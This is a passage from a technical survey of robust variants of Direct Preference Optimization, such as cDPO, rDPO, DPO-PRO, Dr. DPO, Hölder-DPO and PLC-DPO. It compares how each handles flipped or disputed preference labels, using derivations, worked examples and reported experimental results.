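Without such knowledge, the developer has to tune the radius, and held-out comparisons from the training source are a poor guide. They contain no shift, so in principle a radius close to zero should perform best on them. In Mandal and colleagues' experiment the largest radius performed best instead, but its accuracy on HHH Alignment was 4.7 points below that of ordinary DPO.

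A setting that works in one experiment may not carry over to another. The best radius in the table is 0.4 for MT Bench, 0.8 for HHH Alignment and 0.2 for reward models trained on the same data. For KLDPO, even the meaning of a given τ changes with β and as training progresses.

A more informative check is to hold out a whole source of comparisons, such as one country or one kind of prompt, and choose the radius that performs best on it. This requires some record of where the comparisons came from, but only for the validation data. It also assumes that future users will differ from the annotators in roughly the way the held-out source does.

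## Allowing for flipped labels in each comparison

An adversary that reweights whole comparisons can shift weight onto mislabeled comparisons and difficult prompts as easily as onto a neglected group. A narrower approach keeps every prompt and pair of responses at its original weight and allows only for the possibility that the label is wrong.

### The worst case for one label

Suppose the adversary may flip the label of a comparison with any probability up to ρ. A flip changes the loss from log(1 + exp(−m)) to log(1 + exp(m)), and the two differ by exactly the margin:

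log(1 + exp(m)) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + m.

Flipping with probability q therefore adds qm to the expected loss. If m is positive, the adversary flips as often as the limit allows. If m is negative, the policy already favours the rejected response, so a flip would lower the loss and the adversary leaves the label alone. The worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρ × max(m, 0).

Jian and Yang derive this formula as the label component of their three-level method, with a separate ρ for each group. For positive m its slope is ρ − σ(−m), which is zero at

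m = log((1 − ρ) / ρ).

The best margin is 4.60 for ρ = 0.01, 2.20 for ρ = 0.1, and zero once ρ reaches 0.5. Ordinary DPO sets no such limit for a single label, but this limit still allows very large changes in the odds. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

Jian and Yang also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with only this component switched on. They simulated a change in preferences by mixing two reward functions in different proportions. Under that change, average accuracy was 83.3% and worst-group accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 82.9% and 78.2% for DPO. On unshifted data, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.6%. A version that perturbed only the prompts did better under the same change, at 85.0% on average and 83.0% for the worst group, even though it was not the component designed for label shifts.

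### Two corrections without an adversary

Label smoothing replaces each label with a mixture, treating it as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, called the resulting method conservative DPO, or cDPO. Its loss is

(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε log(1 + exp(m)) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + εm.

For positive margins, this equals the worst-case loss with ρ = ε. The two differ only when the policy favours the rejected response. In that case, cDPO's loss is slightly lower than DPO's, while the worst-case loss is the same as DPO's.

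Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the correction. Their loss, rDPO, is

log(1 + exp(−m)) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

They assume that someone has already flipped each label at random with probability ε, which must be below one half. If the clean label has margin m, those flips raise the average DPO loss by εm. The correction term equals −εm/(1 − 2ε) on an unflipped label and +εm/(1 − 2ε) on a flipped one, so on average it contributes

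−(1 − ε) × εm/(1 − 2ε) + ε × εm/(1 − 2ε) = −εm.

The two effects cancel, and the expected loss on noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones.

The gradient weights show how each method treats a single comparison. The table uses a flip rate of 0.1. A negative weight means training lowers the margin.

| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 1 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Worst-case flips | 0.95 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
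| cDPO | 0.85 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| rDPO | 1.08 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

rDPO does not try to identify the flipped comparisons. It pushes harder on every label, including the wrong ones. This works on average because right labels outnumber wrong ones, but it needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO would need with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

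### Adding noise and removing it

In the 80/20 example, the three losses give different margins for A at the same assumed rate.

| Assumed flip rate | Worst-case flips | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.75 | no limit |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | no limit |

At a rate of 0.1, cDPO behaves as if someone had flipped a tenth of the observed labels again. The share favouring B becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, and the best margin is log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. The worst-case adversary flips only labels favouring A, because those are the ones the policy fits. This raises B's share to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% and lowers the margin to 0.94.

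rDPO runs the same calculation backwards. It finds the clean share that would turn into 20% after random flips at a rate of 0.1. That share is (0.2 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%, which gives a margin of log 7 = 1.95.

So the first two methods hedge against label noise, and rDPO corrects for it. If a tenth of the labels are random flips, rDPO recovers the right margin, while smoothing adds more noise. But if the 20% are a stable minority and no label is wrong, rDPO raises the minority's loss from 1.61 under ordinary DPO to 2.08. Training with smoothing lowers it to 1.35, and training with the worst-case loss lowers it to 1.27.

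### When the assumed rate is wrong

Overestimating the flip rate makes the hedging methods too conservative. In the example, the worst-case margin reaches zero at an assumed rate of 0.375, and cDPO's margin reaches zero at 0.5. At zero margin, the policy learns nothing from the pair.

rDPO fails in the opposite direction. At a rate of 0.2, it attributes every label favouring B to error, so its margin grows without limit. Above that rate the average loss itself falls without limit. The errors are also lopsided. If the true rate is 0.1, assuming zero gives a margin of 1.39 instead of 1.95, whereas assuming 0.2 removes the minority's preference altogether.

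When a pair has only one label, all its observed labels agree, so the rDPO loss on it has no minimum at any positive flip rate ε. Ordinary DPO also lets the margin between the two responses grow, but its gradient weight shrinks towards zero, while rDPO's never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 at a flip rate of 0.1. In practice, something else has to stop the growth, such as early stopping or parameters shared across many comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof assumes that the parameters are bounded.

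Their theory also assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, which they suggest tuning by cross-validation. Held-out labels from the same source are poorly suited to this because they are flipped at the same rate. In the example, the held-out DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so choosing the assumed rate by this loss always gives zero. Held-out accuracy is 80% for any positive margin, so it cannot be used to choose between rates.

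Published noise estimates don't reliably give the rate of flipped labels either. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20% to 40%, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. A developer who used such a figure as the flip rate in rDPO would treat some real disagreement as error.

### Tests of the debiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO under the conditions it assumes. They had GPT-2-large complete film reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels at random. They then used the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, where the flip rate is unknown. The dialogue columns give the percentage improvement over the starting model's win rate against the responses the annotators chose.

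| Training | Film reviews, mean reward | Dialogue, GPT-2-large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| cDPO | 0.83 | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 24.3 | 51.2 |

On film reviews, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. cDPO's poor result is expected from the arithmetic. If everyone agrees about a pair, flipping labels at a rate of 0.4 leaves a 60/40 split, and smoothing at the same rate reduces it to 52/48. The best margin is then 0.08 for cDPO, compared with 0.41 for ordinary DPO.

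Although cDPO failed, label smoothing did help in training a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning then reached a reward of 0.87, compared with 0.78 without smoothing and 0.94 with the debiased loss.

The dialogue results are weaker evidence for rDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four rates for rDPO, chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and then used it for cDPO too. A lower rate might have suited cDPO better. Language models judged the responses, so the comparison does not show how the annotators would have rated them.

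### Flip rates that differ between comparisons

Real labeling mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across comparisons. An annotator is more likely to mislabel two long, similar answers than a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts this rate from the lengths of the responses, the probabilities the policy assigns to them, and the rewards implied by the policy. Training alternates between updating this predictor and updating the policy.

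FA-DPO fits the probability of the label as recorded, flips included:

−log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)].

Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that this loss is a biased estimate of the clean DPO loss, but the bias does not move the minimum. In the 80/20 example with a flip rate of 0.1, this loss also gives a margin of 1.95.

FA-DPO gives little weight to a comparison that contradicts a confident policy. At a margin of −3 and a flip rate of 0.1, its gradient weight is 0.26, compared with 0.95 for DPO and 1.08 for rDPO. If the estimated flip rate exceeds one half, FA-DPO reverses the label.

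With one label per pair, the flip rate and the true preference are hard to separate. If 80% of labels favor one answer, the share of people who actually prefer it could be 80% with no flips, 87.5% with a flip rate of 0.1, or 100% with a flip rate of 0.2. FA-DPO can distinguish these cases only through its assumptions about which features make people err. If a minority reliably prefers long answers, the predictor may mistake that preference for a higher flip rate on pairs with long answers.

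Methods that assume random flips also fail when the flips follow a pattern. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that a noise-corrected form of DPO did well under random flips but not when an attacker chose which labels to flip. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, as they might with a biased annotator. At a flip rate of 0.4, none of the methods tested recovered the direction of the true preference.

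### DPO-PRO: doubt in proportion to disagreement

Some data sets contain more than a single label for each pair. Several annotators may have voted, or a language model may have judged the pair repeatedly, so that the developer can estimate q, the probability that A wins. Kim and colleagues build their method, DPO-PRO, around this estimate. The adversary can replace q with any p that satisfies

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ.

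The left side is the chi-squared divergence between the two label distributions. The adversary always moves against the policy, so if the margin m favours A, it lowers A's probability to

p = max(0, q − √(ρ q(1 − q))).

The resulting loss is the DPO loss for q plus min(q, √(ρ q(1 − q))) × m. This is the same kind of penalty as for worst-case flips, but its size now depends on how divided the labels are. With ρ = 0.1, the penalty has the following effect.

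| Estimated share for A | Worst-case share | DPO margin | DPO-PRO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

In the first row, the adversary can push A's share below one half, so the policy does best by favouring neither response.

Kim and colleagues object that an adversary over the whole data set can favour unlikely prompts and responses. They also object that KLDPO and similar methods approximate the worst case during training, whereas DPO-PRO has an exact formula for each comparison and adds almost no computation. However, DPO-PRO gives each comparison its own budget, so the adversary cannot move weight between comparisons to concentrate on a group that the policy serves badly across many prompts.

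The last row of the table matters most in practice. With one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the adversary cannot change it, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. DPO-PRO then treats a wrong label as certain, whereas Jian and Yang's penalty applies in full to a single label. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first. With labels smoothed to 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, the loss for positive margins is the same as cDPO's at a flip rate of 0.12.

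### DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, a data set of about 60,000 comparisons. They used a reward model to define the true preference probabilities, then mixed in flipped labels at rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The baselines were DPO and DrDPO, which gives less weight to pairs that fit badly. The reward model scored the trained models' responses, and GPT-4o-mini judged them against the chosen responses in UltraFeedback.

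| Training | Win rate, no noise | Win rate, 0.3 | Win rate, 0.6 | Reward, no noise | Reward, 0.3 | Reward, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| DrDPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 781 | 656 | 499 |

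At a noise level of 0.3, every version of DPO-PRO had a lower win rate and a lower reward than both baselines. Compared with DPO, win rates were 1.0 to 2.9 points lower and rewards were 16 to 73 points lower. The first version of the paper states that DPO-PRO led at every noise level on the reward-based measures, but its own table contradicts this. The later version, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges the losses.

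DPO-PRO won at 0.6, but more than half of the labels are flipped at that level. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and 90% of people truly prefer A, which corresponds to a margin of 2.20.

| Noise level | Share for A in training data | DPO margin | DPO-PRO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.32 | 0 |

At a flip rate of 0.3, most labels are still right, but noise has already made the training signal too weak, and DPO-PRO weakens it further. At 0.6, most labels are wrong, so learning little from them is better than fitting them. The UltraFeedback results fit this pattern. They support DPO-PRO when labels are misleading on average, but not in the more common case where most labels are right.

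The two smaller penalties also raised the reward without noise, which may again reflect reduced overfitting.

### The public-health application

Kim and colleagues developed DPO-PRO for a programme run by ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends health information to mothers by phone. Health workers can make a limited number of live calls each week, which the simulation sets at 210 for 2,100 mothers. A language model turns an instruction, such as to prioritise young, low-income mothers, into a formula for valuing calls, and a planning algorithm uses it to decide whom to call.

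Having people compare two formulas is slow and expensive because they would have to work out the consequences of each. GPT-4o-mini therefore compared the simulated outcomes of 9,500 pairs of formulas, judging each pair ten times to provide the estimate q.

In the first version, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and no added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons with formulas from the training data, and DPO won 55.0%. With noise at 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9% and DPO won 45.0%. Robustness could explain a smaller drop in DPO-PRO's win rate under noise, but not a rise of almost 29 points.

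The later version used Phi-3-mini and added a second measure, the reward under formulas that people had designed.

| Training | Reward, no noise | Reward, 0.3 | Win rate, no noise | Win rate, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| DrDPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
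| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7 | 14.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7 | 17.8 |

DPO-PRO's reward was 1% to 6% higher than DPO's at every radius, but the win rates were mixed. Adding noise raised the reward for every method, including ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already unreliable and that the extra noise discouraged overfitting. If so, the experiment shows that regularization helps on a small, noisy data set, and a larger β or fewer training steps might have provided the same benefit.

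Gemini 2.0, used without further training, did better than all of them. It revised its formulas in response to simulated results and reached a reward of 6,073 and a win rate of 24.8%. DPO-PRO is more practical because it does not require sending sensitive data to an outside service, and its running time does not grow with the number of mothers.

### Rankings of several responses

Some annotators rank a whole list of responses instead of comparing two. The usual model for this is Plackett–Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the full list, then the best of those remaining, and so on. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* applies the worst-case flip to such rankings. The adversary can replace the recorded ranking with another one with probability up to ρ, so the loss is

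(1 − ρ) × loss on the recorded ranking + ρ × loss on the worst ranking.

The worst ranking is always the reverse of the policy's own, with its lowest-scoring response first, so there is no need to check every possible ranking, of which there are 24 for four responses and over 3.6 million for ten. If the policy scores three responses at 2, 1 and 0 and the annotator agrees with that order, the ordinary loss is 0.72 and the loss on the reversed ranking is 3.72. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.87. For two responses, the formula reduces to Jian and Yang's.

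The experiments used UltraFeedback prompts with four responses each. One type of corruption swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked response to the top. The table shows Kendall's τ for Qwen3-8B on clean test rankings. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference ranking, and 0 means no association.

| Training rankings | Not robust | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
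|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-ties swapped in 40% | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-ties swapped in all | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response on top in 40% | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response on top in all | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

A radius of 0.05 lowered performance by 0.015 on clean rankings and raised it by 0.005 to 0.008 in three of the four corrupted settings. The gain was 0.043 in the fourth, where every training ranking had the wrong response on top. Doubling the radius to 0.10 turned all of these gains into losses. The useful range is therefore narrow, and a developer who does not know how much corruption to expect could easily miss it.

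In a second set of experiments, the policy generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. With lists of four responses, a radius of 0.05 raised Qwen3-8B's win rate against the data set's chosen responses from 23.8% to 28.9%, as judged by GPT-4. With only two responses per prompt, the same radius raised it from 25.0% to 27.7%, about half the improvement seen with lists of four. At a radius of 0.02, the win rate barely changed in either case. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B did best at a radius of 0.02, which raised its win rate with lists of four from 5.9% to 10.5%.

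## Giving less weight to pairs that fit badly

rDPO needs an assumed flip rate and applies the same correction to every comparison. Another approach takes the policy's own fit as a clue. If a policy that has learned most of the data still contradicts a label, the label may be wrong, and training can reduce that comparison's weight. The best-known method of this kind is Dr. DPO, short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO", which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced. Despite the name, its weights run in the opposite direction to those of ordinary distributionally robust optimization.

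### A best case in place of a worst case

Let h = log σ(m) be the log-likelihood that the policy assigns to a recorded label. This is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, so a higher h means a better fit. Wu and colleagues first define DRO in the usual way, as maximizing the expected loss over nearby distributions. Their own objective starts instead from

max over Q within radius ρ of the data, of E_Q[h].

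Because maximizing the log-likelihood minimizes the loss, the formula selects the nearby distribution that the policy already fits best, and training improves the policy on that distribution. A worst-case objective would take the minimum of the log-likelihood over nearby distributions, where this formula takes the maximum.

With KL divergence as the distance, each comparison gets a weight proportional to exp(h/β'), where β' is a temperature separate from DPO's β. Since exp(h) = σ(m), the loss is

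−β' log(average of σ(m)^(1/β')).

This is the KLDPO loss with τ replaced by −β'. At the default β' = 1, minimizing it maximizes the average probability that the policy gives to the recorded labels, whereas DPO maximizes the average logarithm of that probability. The logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, so DPO heavily penalizes giving any label a very low probability. The average probability hardly changes when the probability of one label falls from 1% to 0.1%.

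Wu and colleagues illustrate the weights with two comparisons, one clean with h = −0.1 and one flipped with h = −1.0. The table adds β' = 1 and the weights that favour high loss.

| Weighting | Weight at h = −0.1 | Weight at h = −1.0 | Weighted total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, β' = 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 1 | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Towards high loss, τ = 1 | 0.58 | 1.42 | 1.48 |
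| Towards high loss, τ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the first row, which they work out, the result is close to the best case the weights could produce, because a log-likelihood of −0.2 is a better fit than −1.1. They conclude that the weights qualify as "a worst-case distribution" because −0.2 is greater than −1.1.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues defend calling Dr. DPO a form of DRO. They describe DRO as maximizing some criterion over distributions near the training data and then optimizing the model on the result. They say the criterion is traditionally a loss but varies between applications. Dr. DPO fits that broad description. They also treat Q as an "ideal" distribution that ranks every pair correctly, which training should look for rather than guard against. That aim is reasonable when some labels are wrong, and it explains why the method gives more weight to pairs that fit well.

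The usual guarantee does not hold for Dr. DPO, however. Theorem 4.2 in the Dr. DPO paper states that the loss on any distribution within the radius is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a sampling term that vanishes as data accumulate, but the proof uses the log-likelihood where it needs the loss. In the example with β' = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is 0.45, while the average loss on the observed data, which always lie within the radius, is 0.55. With the sign corrected, the proof gives a lower bound on the loss for nearby distributions instead of an upper bound.

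In later work, Jian and Yang follow the implication of Dr. DPO's name and list the method beside rDPO as protection against preference-level shifts. They do not discuss whether it gives more or less weight to pairs that fit badly.

### The 80/20 example

When 80% of annotators prefer A and 20% prefer B, the Dr. DPO loss is

−β' log[0.8 σ(m)^(1/β') + 0.2 σ(−m)^(1/β')].

For β' above 1, its minimum is at m = log 4 × β'/(β' − 1).

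| β' | Margin for A | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO (β' → ∞) | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 1.85 | 0.15 | 1.99 |
| 2 | log 16 = 2.77 | 0.06 | 2.83 |
| 1 (default) | no limit | towards 0 | no limit |

At β' = 1, the average probability of the labels is 0.2 + 0.6σ(m), which keeps rising as m grows. The minority's labels slow the policy's move towards A but never stop it. The same would happen with a 51/49 split. In the 80/20 example, rDPO's margin grows without limit only if the developer assumes a flip rate of at least 20%, whereas Dr. DPO's does so at its default setting.

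Below β' = 1, the outcome depends on where training starts. At β' = 0.5, a policy that began with a margin below −1.39 would move towards B without limit, even though the majority prefers A. A policy that starts from the reference policy has a margin of zero, so it moves towards A. On real data, training shifts weight towards whichever pattern the policy learns first and away from labels that contradict it.

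### Results on Anthropic HH

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic HH (also called HH-RLHF). They randomly swapped between 0% and 40% of the training labels and kept β' at 1. Accuracy is measured on the test comparisons, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response to the one the annotator chose.

| Training | Accuracy, no flips | 20% | 40% | Win rate, no flips | 40% |
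|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise level. It scored 2.6 points above DPO without added flips and 3.6 points above it at 40% flips. Adding flips still lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DPO, so most of its advantage at 40% was already present with the original labels.

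The win rates are harder to interpret. Flipping 40% of the labels raised Dr. DPO's win rate by 5 points, and by 3 points when Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 evaluation at a temperature of 0.7. Wrong labels cannot have taught the model what people prefer. Perhaps GPT-4 favors something other than what the HH annotators chose, so learning less from their labels could raise the win rate. The 12.7-point lead over DPO with 40% of the labels flipped is therefore weaker evidence of noise resistance than the accuracy figures.

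Other groups have found smaller effects. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared several robust losses with DPO trained on the same data, over 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark. Dr. DPO's average win rate was 50.3%, practically a tie. A Dr. DPO model trained with 30% of labels flipped beat DPO trained on clean labels on only 33.8% of the 80 prompts in the Vicuna set.

### What a gain without added flips implies

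Wu and colleagues infer from Dr. DPO's 2.6-point gain on the original labels that Anthropic HH already contains label noise. They note that rDPO also did better on this data set with an assumed flip rate of 0.1. Some of the labels are surely mistakes, but Dr. DPO discounts real disagreement in the same way, so we can't tell from the gain which of the two it discounted.

Test accuracy does not settle this either, because the test labels come from the same pool of annotators. If a fifth of the annotators reliably prefer blunt answers, a policy that ignores their training labels will get their test comparisons wrong, but its overall accuracy may still rise if it predicts everyone else's choices better.

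The gain might also have little to do with wrong labels. IPO's squared loss does not model label noise, yet IPO improved on DPO's accuracy by an average of 3.8% in relative terms across the noise levels. On a set of Reddit summaries with no labels deliberately flipped, Dr. DPO won 62% to 71% of comparisons at sampling temperatures up to 0.5, while DPO won 45% to 47%. Label noise could explain a gap that wide only if a great many summaries were mislabeled, and a poorly chosen learning rate or β for DPO could also produce one. Wu and colleagues used the same fixed learning rate and β for both methods.

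In Jian and Yang's emotion benchmark, a known reward function supplies the labels, so there are no mistakes to discount. Dr. DPO's average accuracy was below DPO's in all ten combinations of model and test shift. Without any shift, it was 84.8% against DPO's 86.9% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 84.2% against 88.8% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Worst-group accuracy was lower in eight of the ten combinations, though the groups are clusters of similar text, not groups of people. These results fit Wu and colleagues' inference that Dr. DPO helps when labels are noisy, and they show that it can lower accuracy when labels aren't noisy.

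### Hölder-DPO: estimating how many labels are wrong

A stricter standard of robustness asks what happens to a single label as it contradicts the policy more and more strongly. If its influence on the trained parameters falls to zero, statisticians call the loss redescending. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, built Hölder-DPO to have this property. It minimizes the average of

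−(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ + γ σ(m)^(1+γ),

where γ controls how strongly the loss discounts poor fits. Differentiating gives each comparison a gradient weight proportional to σ(m)^γ σ(−m)². The table scales each method's weights to 1 at a margin of zero.

| Loss | Margin −6 | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Dr. DPO, β' = 1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
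| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |

Both alternatives concentrate on comparisons the policy is undecided about. Dr. DPO's gradient contains the factor σ(m)^(1/β'), which vanishes for the same reason as the factor σ(m)^γ in Fujisawa and colleagues' proof, provided that the policy fits the rest of the data reasonably well. Their statement that Dr. DPO is not redescending, and that its limit is a non-zero constant as for DPO, therefore does not follow from its loss. Hölder-DPO differs in degree, with weights that fall faster.

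The more original part is an estimate of the share of wrong labels, which needs no clean data. After training, it equals

1 − mean(σ(m)) × mean(σ(m)^γ) / mean(σ(m)^(1+γ)).

If the policy gives 80% of the labels a probability near 1 and the rest a probability near 0, the formula gives 20%. The method then flags the 20% of comparisons with the lowest probabilities. (The printed version takes the smaller of the estimate and zero, which would never be positive. Fujisawa and colleagues evidently mean the larger.)

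A stable minority produces the same numbers as wrong labels do. In the 80/20 example with γ = 2, Hölder-DPO's margin grows without limit, as Dr. DPO's does at its default. When the margin reaches 3, Hölder-DPO estimates that 19% of the labels are wrong, and the comparisons it flags are the minority's. Fujisawa and colleagues write that their approach treats minority opinions as "noise to be filtered out", which they consider reasonable for removing toxic text or following instructions. Where minority views matter, they recommend group-robust methods instead.

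They tested detection on film reviews, keeping only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment so that every original label was right. When they flipped 40% of the labels, the estimate depended heavily on γ.

| γ | Estimated share flipped | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 0.898 |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 0.942 |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 0.945 |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 0.956 |
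| 8 | 44% | 79% | 0.947 |

At the default γ = 2, nearly every label the method flagged had been flipped, but it found only about 55% of the flipped labels. At γ = 6 it found about 86%. The method also trained better policies than competing methods under heavy noise. On multilingual conversations with 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with it reached a win rate of 63.1%, compared with 60.6% for Dr. DPO and 58.0% for DPO.

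Hölder-DPO estimates that about 25% of the original Anthropic HH labels are wrong. This figure is rough, since changing γ alone moved the estimate from 24% to 44% in the controlled test. Many of the flagged labels also do not appear to be simple flips. Fujisawa and colleagues found that the flagged examples often involve requests a model should refuse, where both responses provide the information anyway. Annotators then have to choose between two bad answers, and they may reasonably disagree about which is worse.

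Removing the flagged comparisons raised GPT-4 win rates for every training method. Ordinary DPO on the filtered data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full data. So the filter removed comparisons that made responses worse as judged by GPT-4. But GPT-4's ratings can differ from those of the annotators whose labels were removed, so they don't show whether those annotators would also find the responses better.

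### PLC-DPO: reversing a label

A comparison with a flipped label would be useful if training could reverse it. Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, softly sorts each comparison into three cases. It trains on a "clean" comparison as recorded, reverses a "flip", and pulls the margin of a "tie" towards zero.

The method standardizes the margin by subtracting its running average over recent batches and dividing by its running standard deviation. It scores the three cases as z, −z and −|z|, where z is the standardized margin, then divides each score by a temperature, adjusts it by a starting weight, and converts the results into shares that sum to one. Early training uses plain DPO, and the loss stays close to DPO's on comparisons where no case clearly dominates.

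Because the margins are standardized, the score can point towards a flip even when the policy agrees with the label. If two comparisons have margins of 1 and 5, the average is 3, and the one with a margin of 1 gets z = −1 because its agreement is weaker than average. This may be why the flip case received 27% of the total weight in a test with only 5% of labels flipped. Its share rose to 47% when 30% were flipped, so the weights respond to errors but do not measure the error rate.

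In the 80/20 example, a minority comparison always has z = −2, whatever the size of the margin. With temperatures of 1 and equal starting weights, PLC-DPO gives the flip case 96% of the weight for that comparison. Dr. DPO would give the comparison less weight, but PLC-DPO treats it as another preference for A.

Reversing labels helps when they really are wrong. Across the 57 combinations, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for rDPO, the next best method. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average win rate across four benchmarks was 59.0% for the full method, 53.4% for a version that only reduced the weight of uncertain comparisons, and 51.6% for a version without the flip case. A reward model judged most of these contests, and it too reflects some average of people's preferences.

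The tie case could protect real disagreement by keeping the policy neutral. Cho and colleagues checked this on MultiPref, a data set with several human judgements per pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they diverged, and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie. These averages follow the expected order, but the differences are too small to change training much. With equal starting weights and temperatures, the tie score can never exceed both of the other scores.

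Cho and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce the policy's early mistakes, since the method relies on the policy to correct the labels it is trained on. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped comparison had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but many correct labels still had higher flip weights than some wrong ones.

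### Random flips and targeted flips

How well discounting works also depends on which labels are wrong. Jian and Yang flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels in their emotion benchmark and tested LLaMA-3.2-1B on clean comparisons. They flipped labels either at random or, to simulate an attack, on the comparisons with the largest reward differences, where the right answer is clearest. They ran their own method, TPO, with only its penalty for worst-case flips switched on.

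Under random flips, rDPO did best, as expected from its assumptions, even though its assumed flip rate could not exceed 0.2. TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. Under targeted flips, Dr. DPO did well at low rates, but TPO overtook every other method at higher rates.

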